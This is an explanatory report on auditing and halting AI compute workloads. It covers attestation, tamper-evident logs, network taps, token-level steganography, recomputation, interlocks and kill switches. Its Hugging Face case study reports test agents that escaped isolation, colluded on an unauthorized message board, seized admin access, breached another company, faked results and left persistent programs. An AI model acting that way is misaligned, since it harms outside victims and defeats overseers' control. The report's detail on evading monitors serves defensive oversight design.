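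### Commands that engineers issue after launch

Engineers who fine-tune a model can't decide on every command before the machine starts. They change settings and write new code as they see results, and a launch report covers none of this. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, address this problem for a company that lets outside engineers work on its private data, where the engineers don't want to show their code to the company or an auditor.

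INTCC separates the engineers' workspace from the data. The workspace contains only stand-ins for the data and the model. A command goes through these steps:

1. An engineer writes ordinary Python code that uses a stand-in, for example to run a training step.
2. The workspace sends the name of the operation and a random identifier for the data to a separate part of the system, the runtime, which attestation covers.
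3. The runtime checks the operation against the rules and performs it on the real data.
4. It returns another identifier, or the actual result if the rules class that result as safe to release.
5. It records the operation, the sensitivity of its inputs and outputs, and whether it allowed the operation.

Every result inherits the highest sensitivity level among its inputs. Only approved functions, such as one that removes names from text, can lower that level.

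At the end of the task, the runtime hashes its record and puts the hash in a signed attestation report. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the record has the reported hash and that every operation in it followed the rules. This kind of proof lets the auditor verify both claims without learning what the engineers did.

Bing and colleagues tested INTCC on an AMD server with one NVIDIA H100. It blocked every attempt to print, save or send private data. When a simulated dishonest operator skipped some updates to the model's weights, a later audit detected the omission. INTCC increased fine-tuning time by less than 5% for models of up to 8 billion parameters and data analysis time by less than 17%. Producing a proof took about nine seconds.

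The rules in these tests controlled where private data could go. An AI auditor may care more about what the model learns and would then need different rules, perhaps allowing training only on approved datasets. The record contains the names of operations, so such rules seem possible, but Bing and colleagues didn't test any. They also acknowledge that INTCC doesn't stop covert channels, such as leaking information through the time an operation takes.

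### Extending the proof to GPUs

A confidential VM protects the server's main memory, but a GPU needs the weights and data to be readable in its own memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode to protect them there with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how this mode works from NVIDIA's drivers, its patents and their own experiments.

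The mode works only when the GPU belongs to a confidential VM. The guest and the GPU agree on keys. The guest encrypts data and places it in shared memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it into a protected region the host can't read. This slows transfers, but AI programs can run without changes.

Each GPU also has its own identity key fused into the chip and can attest to its firmware and settings. A verifier program inside the confidential VM collects the GPU's chain of five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the chain. The program checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The GPU then signs a report with 64 measurement records, and the program compares them with approved values that it downloads from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can allow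 the GPU to start work.

A remote auditor can rely on the confidential VM's check of the GPU only after attesting the VM itself, because a tampered VM could approve any GPU. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil's first boot program collects the GPU's report and attaches the outcome to the processor's report.

GPU identities could also help the auditor look for unmonitored machines. In the example cluster, the auditor should receive reports from 1,024 different GPUs, eight from each server. If only 1,016 reported, the missing eight might be working elsewhere. The operator could still detach a GPU after the check and give it to another virtual machine, so the auditor would have to repeat the check at unpredictable times. Even then, the auditor would have no evidence about undeclared GPUs.

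A GPU's report identifies its firmware but not the model it runs or the job it performs, so the auditor has to learn about the model and the job from software in the guest. INTCC's runtime, for instance, records each operation before passing it on, which lets it recover some of the information that GPU passthrough hides from a hypervisor.

Support for large workloads has lagged behind the basic technology. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could test only one, because confidential mode on that machine didn't support several GPUs together. The tenant in the example needs all eight. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* excludes TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from confidential VMs. Google also doesn't let customers convert an existing machine into a confidential VM, so a tenant who agreed to an audit would have to move its workload to new machines.

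### When the chips' owner is the party under audit

The auditor has to trust the chip maker for almost everything in a report. When a GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's approved values, the auditor knows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA has released, but not whether the firmware contains a flaw or a back door, because NVIDIA keeps most of it secret. Gu and colleagues could not even establish which of the GPU's internal processors performs some of the security functions.

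The chip maker's signing keys are a further weakness. Anyone who could use them to certify a false key could create valid reports for software that no chip had ever loaded. Gloria Z thinks an international agreement probably couldn't rely only on chip makers from one country, since that country's government might pressure them.

People with physical access to the machines have also defeated some of these protections. NVIDIA says its confidential computing doesn't cover physical attacks, and Qu and colleagues also exclude them from RealmEye's scope. This may be an acceptable risk in an ordinary rented cloud, because the tenant has no physical access to the machines, and locked cages and cameras make it harder for the operator's employees to tamper with the hardware unnoticed.

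A developer with its own data centre controls the server cages and security cameras, so it can take a server out of use and work on it for months. If it obtained a chip's signing key, it could send the auditor false reports that the agreed monitor was running while the server ran something else. The auditor would need some control over the building, such as seals on the servers or an inspector on site, before relying heavily on those reports.

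Gloria Z is hopeful about the approach but not about current hardware. Gloria Z considers today's confidential VMs "unacceptably vulnerable" to physical attacks, software bugs and side-channel leaks when the adversary is a state that wants to train a model secretly. Years of testing and repair are expected to reduce these problems, helped by companies' desire to sell private AI services. A more serious obstacle is that outsiders cannot inspect the hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products already include such designs, but the factories that make the chips are still hard to check.

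Gloria Z sees no settled way to establish trust in the makers that create and certify the chips' keys, or to prove that a data centre has declared all its work. An auditor can still use attestation in a rented cloud today to confirm that a tenant has loaded the agreed monitor. If the developer owns the chips, the auditor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as the results of recomputing a sample of the declared work on other machines.

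## Tamper-evident logs, network taps and recomputation

An auditor who wants to recompute a sample of a tenant's work needs a record that the tenant can't rewrite undetected once it knows which part the auditor has chosen. The tenant can edit ordinary log files, and cryptography can't prevent that, but it can make sure the auditor notices any edits.

### A four-entry hash chain

Each link in a hash chain is a hash of the previous link and the new log entry. A processor's running total records startup software in the same way. Suppose the tenant keeps a log of one agent's actions. The four-character links below are invented, and real ones usually have 64 characters.

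| Entry | Original text | Original link | Link after a change to entry two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent starts | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 09:05 Agent pays supplier $9,000 | a97b | 03d8 |
| 3 | 09:06 Agent deletes a file | 61f0 | e52c |
| 4 | 09:10 Agent stops | d83a | 7b19 |

The tenant later changes the payment in entry two to $90. If it doesn't change the links, the auditor recalculates the second link, gets 03d8 instead of a97b, and knows something is wrong. The tenant could replace that link too, but then the third link would no longer match, because 61f0 depends on a97b. To remove every mismatch, the tenant has to replace links two, three and four. The chain is then consistent, and an auditor who sees it for the first time can't tell that it was altered.

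The auditor therefore needs a link from before the change. If the logging software sent d83a to the auditor at 09:10, a log that ends in 7b19 can't be the original. A log that ends in 61f0, as it would if the tenant had deleted the last entry, can't be the original either.

The tenant can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent a link, so if it sends one only at midnight, it can alter up to a day's entries. A link is normally 32 bytes, so sending one every second would take less than 3 megabytes a day. Each entry should also include a random number. Otherwise, the auditor could work out a confidential payment by hashing every plausible amount until one matched.

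### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward when the auditor wants to check one entry among millions, because the auditor has to follow the links from that entry to one it already holds. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. With four entries, the tenant would:

1. hash each entry separately to get A, B, C and D;
2. hash A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD;
3. hash AB and CD together to get a single value, the root, and send it to the auditor.

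To prove later that entry two was in the log, the tenant discloses the entry and the hashes A and CD. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, combines B with A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the root. If the tenant has altered the entry, the result won't match the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries. In a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

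A hash chain or hash tree cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent starts, makes a payment and deletes a file, but the logging software never records the payment. The chain then links the start directly to the deletion, and every link is valid. A false entry also gets a valid link. The auditor therefore needs a recorder that captures everything passing a certain point, so that neither the tenant nor an agent can choose what to leave out.

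### Network taps and the MIRI design

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators, and telecommunications companies use them to intercept communications for law enforcement. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya proposes using taps to check AI workloads.

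The design is for an agreement between rival governments, so it assumes that the checked party may be a state working with all its companies. In the example cluster, this would mean that the tenant and the cloud operator might be cheating together. The system would work as follows:

1. A tap on every link between the monitored machines and the outside world hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
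2. The tap sends the hashes to the auditor over an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the checked party an identical copy. The checked party hashes its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The checked party keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
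4. The auditor later chooses some hashes at random and challenges the checked party to produce the data behind them.
5. The checked party enters the data into an isolated group of computers in its own building. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the computation and look for violations of the rules.
6. The auditor receives a short verdict, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

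Both sides must be able to trust this isolated environment, but they don't have to trust the same chip. The environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the checked party, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Every cluster receives the same data, and the environment releases a verdict only if they all agree. In a commercial audit, a cloud operator independent of the tenant could provide the third cluster.

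If the checked party can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the manifest may be false or a machine may have made an error, so someone has to investigate.

The position of the taps determines what they can record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on a chip's connections to its memory or to other chips, and further out on network cards and switches. It also warns about the amount of data. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so taps close to the chips would have to record only random samples.

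Cankaya prefers to start with the outer links, which carry prompts and answers and much less data than the links between GPUs. Those internal links mostly carry intermediate results that mean little on their own. A few hundred GPUs can serve a model as a self-contained group with its own taps. Training would need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster internal links.

Agents also contact outside services over the outer links. After an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the auditor could demand all the traffic from the hours in question instead of a random sample. If that traffic was encrypted, the tap would have hashed the encrypted version, and the tenant would need to have kept the keys. The taps sit outside the servers, so they would work equally well with bare metal and confidential VMs.

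### Messages hidden in recorded traffic

A cheater could run undeclared work on the monitored machines and hide the results in traffic that looks legitimate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would remove many of the ways to do this. The gateway would overwrite packet fields whose values are arbitrary with random numbers. Each side would contribute to the numbers and commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither could choose the result. The gateway would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message.

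A cheater could hide much more data in the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from several likely ones. Even if the auditor repeats the same random choices, rounding differences can make more than one token look legitimate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between them. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would need about two months to leak the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model.

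Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues described it, but they expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would work only if guards and sensors ruled out every other way for the checked party to get data out of the building, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent along the power lines. Even then, the gateway would not stop undeclared work whose results stayed inside the building.

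### How many samples an auditor needs

Suppose a fraction *f* of the recorded work is undeclared or falsely described. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independently chosen records are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The auditor's chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
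|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion requests as about a million, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole.

The formula assumes that checks always catch false records. If they caught only half, 300 checks would detect cheating in 1% of records with a probability of about 78% instead of 95%. Checks can also fail accurate records. If that happened once in 1,000 times, an audit of 300 accurate records would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A tenant caught cheating could then blame a malfunction. Cankaya recognizes this problem and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify the procedure.

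Random sampling is best at detecting cheating that makes up a measurable share of the work. If an agent made one harmful request among 10 million, 3,000 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The auditor would need other evidence, such as a complaint from the victim, to know where to look.

The auditor also can't sample work that left no trace at the taps. As an additional check, Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for unpredictable pieces of it. If the machine returns them quickly enough, it has no room for an undeclared model. But the check would interrupt normal work, and filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes.

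### Whether exact recomputation is practical

Comparing outputs exactly requires software that gives the same result every time, and AI software often doesn't seem to. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it batches together.

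One objection to the whole design is that exact recomputation fails if any component behaves unpredictably, and some components are proprietary code that a tenant can't fix. A rule requiring deterministic software everywhere could slow down honest developers as much as cheaters, and the software would have to stay deterministic after every update. Developers would then have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

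The best evidence against this objection comes from Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The experiments used two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on several types of NVIDIA GPU, without modifying the programs or switching on their settings for deterministic results. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the following stayed the same:

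- the model of GPU;
- the software versions;
- the model's weights and their numerical format;
- the division of the model among GPUs;
- the batch size.

Only the batch size normally changes while a model is answering requests, so the tenant would need to log just one extra number each time the model runs. By comparison, an earlier method that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%.

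The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their software let parallel parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finished, so even repeated runs on the same machine gave different results. Cankaya traced this to particular code and found that another version avoided it.

The auditor doesn't need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor. In a test with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one section of a small language model. Checking 3,200 requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the example cluster performs in about 11 seconds. Cankaya estimates that three ordinary processors could do this in a day, or perhaps 30 or more if we include the extra work of imitating a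 GPU.

The rounding can itself be evidence that a tenant secretly added its own requests to a batch. The declared batch size would then be wrong, and the recomputed answers would usually differ from the originals in their last digits. However, some batch sizes gave identical results, and with long prompts the differences often disappeared. A tenant could remove this evidence altogether by using software whose results do not depend on batch size.

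*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate test of models that turn text into vectors. Repeated runs gave identical results, but the results changed with batch size or processor type. With one compressed number format, a result also depended on the contents of the other inputs in its batch. The tenant would then have to keep whole batches, because the batch size alone would not be enough to reproduce the result.

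The objection remains much stronger for training. Cankaya tested only inference, and the backward pass often uses the kind of unordered addition that caused the exceptions. Deterministic alternatives exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so an auditor repeating step 50,000 needs the exact weights from step 49,999, or an earlier checkpoint and everything needed to replay the steps since. The auditor also has to keep old software, because in one test a major update changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

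Zero-knowledge proofs, like those INTCC produces, could eventually replace the isolated computers. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, which is plenty for sampling. However, these proofs don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

### Data diodes

Every link into or out of a monitored system could carry more than its designers intended. A data diode is a link that physically restricts data to one direction. In a simple optical version, the sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser.

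A cloud operator could use a data diode, a one-way link, to send hashes or power readings to an auditor. An intruder who took over the auditor's computers would still receive the data but couldn't use the link to send commands to the cluster. The receiver can't report missing messages, so the sender has to number its messages and send them more than once. To order a halt, the auditor would need a second link into the cluster, with its own protections.

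In the MIRI design, the diode points the other way. It lets the auditor's challenges into the isolated environment but stops the tenant's secrets from leaking out. The party being checked can put splitters on both sides of the diode to look for light travelling in the wrong direction.

Verdicts leave on another link, where the checked party's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, removing any message hidden in the light's properties. The equipment can also change the signal's timing. The auditor gets a copy of the converted signal to check that the checked party hasn't altered the verdict. A dishonest auditor could still leak one bit at a time by making its computers disagree on purpose, so Cankaya proposes a limit on how many disagreements the two sides will tolerate.

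### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small, openly designed processor to each accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the AI calculations) and sealing both in a tamper-evident enclosure. In the version they call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through a checking component to reach the accelerator. This would close the gap that GPU passthrough leaves, without relying on a hypervisor.

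The interlock would encrypt data leaving the enclosure and control which other accelerators received the key, so it could limit a training run to an approved set of machines. It could also recompute a random part of each declared operation. For later audits, it could hash the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer would then have to produce the full memory contents and the code and data used to get from one snapshot to the next.

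Petrie and Aarne also show how interlocks could count the operations behind a model. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that has contributed, here 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

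A developer could try to evade the count by finishing one training run and bringing the result back as ordinary data for the next. To make this harder, the interlock could require an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data, or delay the data's use for months.

An interlock inside the chip could observe the most activity, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in frontier AI development. Changing the network card would be faster, but an interlock there would miss the direct exchanges among the eight GPUs in each of the example's servers. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory and up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs, but only 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Replacing network cards might also be expensive for large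 cloud operators that use custom network hardware.

Both sides would have to trust the checking processor and its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne hope that open designs and outside inspection will make this possible, though they think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Cankaya thinks that trying to develop chips that rival states could both trust is a poor use of research effort. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components, and the change is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. An auditor checking a company might accept that risk because an interlock, unlike a passive tap, can stop data and instructions from reaching the accelerator.

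## Halting a workload across many machines

An interlock or a network card can stop one machine, but the example workload runs on 128 servers, and its agents may have started jobs or copied files elsewhere. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event. They point out that refineries and chemical plants already have such systems. Unlike a refinery, however, an AI workload can be quickly copied to another site.

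### Eight ways to stop a workload

The table runs from the mildest method to the most severe.

| Method | Model weights and memory | Evidence | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the agents | Both survive | Survives, and the agents keep producing more | Raise the limit |
| Remove tool credentials | Both survive | Survives, unless the agents delete it | Issue new credentials |
| Cut the network | Both survive | Survives, unless the agents delete it | Reconnect, and repeat interrupted exchanges |
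| Pause virtual processors | Both survive | Stays fixed, so the auditor can copy it | Resume, though outside connections may have closed |
| Detach GPUs | Ordinary memory survives, GPU memory usually doesn't | The GPUs' contents disappear | Reattach the GPUs and reload the last checkpoint |
| End instances | Weights survive on separate storage, memory doesn't | Saved files and outside logs survive | Start new instances from saved files |
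| Let keys expire | Encrypted weights survive, but nobody can load them | Encrypted files become unreadable too | Issue the key again, if a copy exists |
| Remove power | Weights survive on disk, memory doesn't | Disks and outside logs survive | Restore power and restart everything |

Throttling limits how fast the agents can act. If a gateway cut each of 1,000 agents from one outside request a second to one a minute, the total would fall from 1,000 requests a second to about 17. The work continues slowly, and the operator can lift the limit immediately, so an automatic monitor could throttle agents on fairly weak evidence.

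Removing agents' keys and tokens cuts off their access to outside tools. This may not take effect immediately, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Agents may also hold credentials that the tenant never gave them. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents used login details that other people had exposed on the internet.

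Key expiry prevents a restart but may not stop a guest that has already decrypted the weights. If the key's holder destroys every copy of the key, the encrypted weights become permanently unusable. Key destruction is therefore the hardest of these measures to reverse, so an auditor should normally let a key expire and keep a copy in secure storage.

Cutting grid power to a data centre may not shut it down. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Someone would have to switch off the servers directly, or cut the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues also warn that the authorities may struggle to identify the building where an agent is running.

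None of the eight methods affects a copy of the model on someone else's machines. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model. Stopping a training run before it produces a dangerous model is therefore much easier than stopping every later use of that model.

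### Copies, restarts and substitutes

Cloud software often reverses a halt without anyone intending it to. Large clusters use a program called an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes, to keep services available. The tenant sets the number of copies it wants, and the orchestrator replaces any that fail. If the tenant wants 120 copies of its model server and the auditor ends 40, the orchestrator treats this as a hardware fault and tries to start 40 replacements. Task queues cause a similar problem, because when an agent stops before confirming that it has finished a task, the queue usually reassigns the task to another agent.

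A halt of the whole cluster should therefore follow an order like this:

1. Stop the account from starting new machines.
2. Set the orchestrator's required number of copies to zero, and suspend task queues and scheduled jobs.
3. Cut the network for every machine in the account, including idle ones.
4. Pause the guests and copy any memory that may contain evidence.
5. End the instances.

The operator needs the tenant only for the second step, because the orchestrator and the queues normally belong to the tenant. In an emergency, the operator could carry out the first and third steps together and leave the rest until the agents had lost contact with the outside.

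An agent may also continue by switching to a different model. The program that gives an agent its instructions, memory and tools, known as a harness, sends text to a language model and acts on the answers. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness could switch to another company's model if it lost its connection to the first. Many businesses use this technique, called failover, to keep working during ordinary outages. If an auditor halted only the 120 model servers, the agents might be working again a few seconds later.

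Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt, because a harness needs just 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. That may be true of a harness that has already spread to unknown machines, but it is too pessimistic about the example cluster, where the operator knows which servers the tenant rents. If those servers can contact only approved addresses, the harness can't reach a substitute model. The auditor should make sure in advance that this restriction is in place, and should halt the harness as well as the model.

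### Orders and expiring permission

A workload can be set up to run until somebody orders it to stop, or to run only while it holds a lease, which is permission that expires after a fixed time unless the workload renews it. Guillotine's heartbeats are an example of a lease.

Suppose a halt order reaches each of 128 servers with 99% reliability, and failures are independent. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.99^128, or about 28%. In most attempts, at least one server would keep running until somebody noticed and sent the order again. With a lease, a server that loses contact with the auditor stops by itself when the lease ends.

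Leases also cause accidental outages, because the renewal service will sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the workload. Suppose it breaks down *N* times a year, for an average of *m* minutes, and that the lengths of these breakdowns follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones rare. If servers renew every few seconds, a breakdown halts them only when it lasts longer than the lease, *L*:

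accidental halts per year = *N* × e^(−*L*/*m*)

With 50 breakdowns a year and an average of 2 minutes, the results are:

| Length of lease | Accidental halts | Requests that 1,000 agents can make before the lease ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 30 a year | 60,000 |
| 5 minutes | About 4 a year | 300,000 |
| 10 minutes | About 1 every 3 years | 600,000 |
| 30 minutes | Almost none | 1.8 million |

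Each agent in this example makes one request a second. Very long breakdowns are more common in practice than this formula assumes, so even a 30-minute lease would sometimes run out.

The auditor can ease this trade-off by making the first response mild. Suppose each agent slows to one request a minute after 1 minute without renewal and loses its network connection after 10 minutes. The agents could make 60,000 requests in the first minute and about 9,000 in the next nine, or about 69,000 in total, instead of 600,000 at full speed. The cluster would slow down about 30 times a year, usually for a couple of minutes, but would halt completely only about once every three years.

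The auditor could also stop the workload at once by sending an explicit refusal, and rely on the lease expiring if the refusal didn't arrive. Whatever enforces the lease must sit outside the guest, for example in the auditor's hypervisor or on the network card, and must use a clock that the guest can't change.

Accidental halts would be rarer if any one of several services could renew the lease. But an attacker who controlled one service could then keep the workload running even if the others stopped renewing. A lease also gives no protection if a program renews it without checking anything. Renewal should depend on a fresh result, such as a valid attestation report or an uninterrupted stream of logs.

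### Where the time goes

The total delay is the time it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do, send the order and stop the machines. If the 1,000 agents each make one outside request a second, together they make 5 requests during a 5-millisecond delay and 300,000 during a five-minute delay.

Suppose a monitor takes 2 minutes to detect a problem. Staff take another 2½ minutes to decide, and the order takes 2 seconds to reach the servers, which take 28 seconds to stop.

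| Stage | Time | Requests made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 120 seconds | 120,000 |
| Deciding | 150 seconds | 150,000 |
| Sending | 2 seconds | 2,000 |
| Stopping | 28 seconds | 28,000 |
| Total | 300 seconds | 300,000 |

Better equipment for the last two stages could prevent at most 30,000 of these requests. Throttling the agents automatically as soon as the monitor raised its alarm would prevent far more, because they would make about 3,000 requests in the remaining 3 minutes instead of 180,000. The staff would still have the same amount of time to think.

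A 5-millisecond delay is realistic only for requests that break a simple rule, because a proxy on the network card can block those requests on its own.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to have no internet access. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

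| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that they needn't stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
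| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin to stop the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach |
| By 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the main model's family |
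| 29 July | Staff find and stop one more version of the model |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the scale of the agents' activity. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

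OpenAI's alert came just over eight days after the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the staff who received it didn't yet know of any connection with Hugging Face. The attack had ended six days earlier. According to METR, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access to its systems on 13 July, so Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it.

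The next delay, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, lasted 5 hours and 34 minutes. In that time, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys and created an administrator account. At the rate in the earlier example, 1,000 agents could have made about 20 million requests in the same period.

Detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach, and its staff correctly traced it to the test but decided to let the test continue. A lease might not have changed the outcome, because the same staff would probably have renewed it. An outside auditor who received the alert might have judged it differently, but would have needed enough information to disagree with the people who ran the test.

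The break in early July also shows the danger of restarting too soon. Staff rebuilt the software server and closed the routes they knew the agents had used, but the incident response leaders hadn't yet understood why the message board mattered. The agents built a new message board within two days of the restart.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of more of its models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and to find and halt all runs of a given type across the company. It says, in hindsight, that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if staff met both 30-minute targets, the agents in the example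 could make 3.6 million requests in that hour.

### What investigators could reconstruct

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR chose 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The two records let the investigators work out when agents joined, who had assigned tasks to whom, and how the attack had grown out of an attempt to cheat on the test.

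The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened. OpenAI recovered exact times for only 20 of those actions as a check. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because the agents' containers had reset. About 7% of the transcripts included results that the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better fakes. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice.

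OpenAI's agents had less opportunity to alter the evidence in Hugging Face's own records. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. An auditor with access to only one company's logs could have missed this connection.

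### Actions already under way elsewhere

Halting an agent doesn't cancel what it has already asked other systems to do. A bank may still make a scheduled payment, a rented server on another cloud may keep running, and nobody can recall a sent email. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident deliberately left behind programs that would send information to the message board after the agents' runs had ended.

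Later agents can also use what earlier agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and some code left over from the earlier activity, and used them to regain administrator access to the software server. While cleaning up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, which would have remained even if every running agent had been stopped.

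After a halt, the auditor needs a list of the requests the agents recently sent to outside services, which a gateway or network card can record. Someone can then contact the companies that received them, cancel pending transactions and close any accounts the agents opened. The list also helps when the workload restarts, because an agent that sent a payment just before the halt may not have had time to record it and might pay again. If each payment carries a unique number, the bank can reject the duplicate.

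Preventing an action from taking effect is easier than reversing it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that a person should check agents' financial transactions, outside messages and code execution before they affect real systems. Nobody could check 1,000 requests a second. A tenant could instead delay only the actions that are hardest to reverse, such as large payments, for about ten minutes, so that a halt in that time would still prevent them.

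### Stopping the agents without stopping everyone else

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organizations to make sure they could halt agents immediately, if necessary by restricting their network access and communication with the systems that run the model. It also recommended giving each agent a separate identity, short-lived credentials, and a named person responsible for its operation. Formal guidance will replace the advice later.

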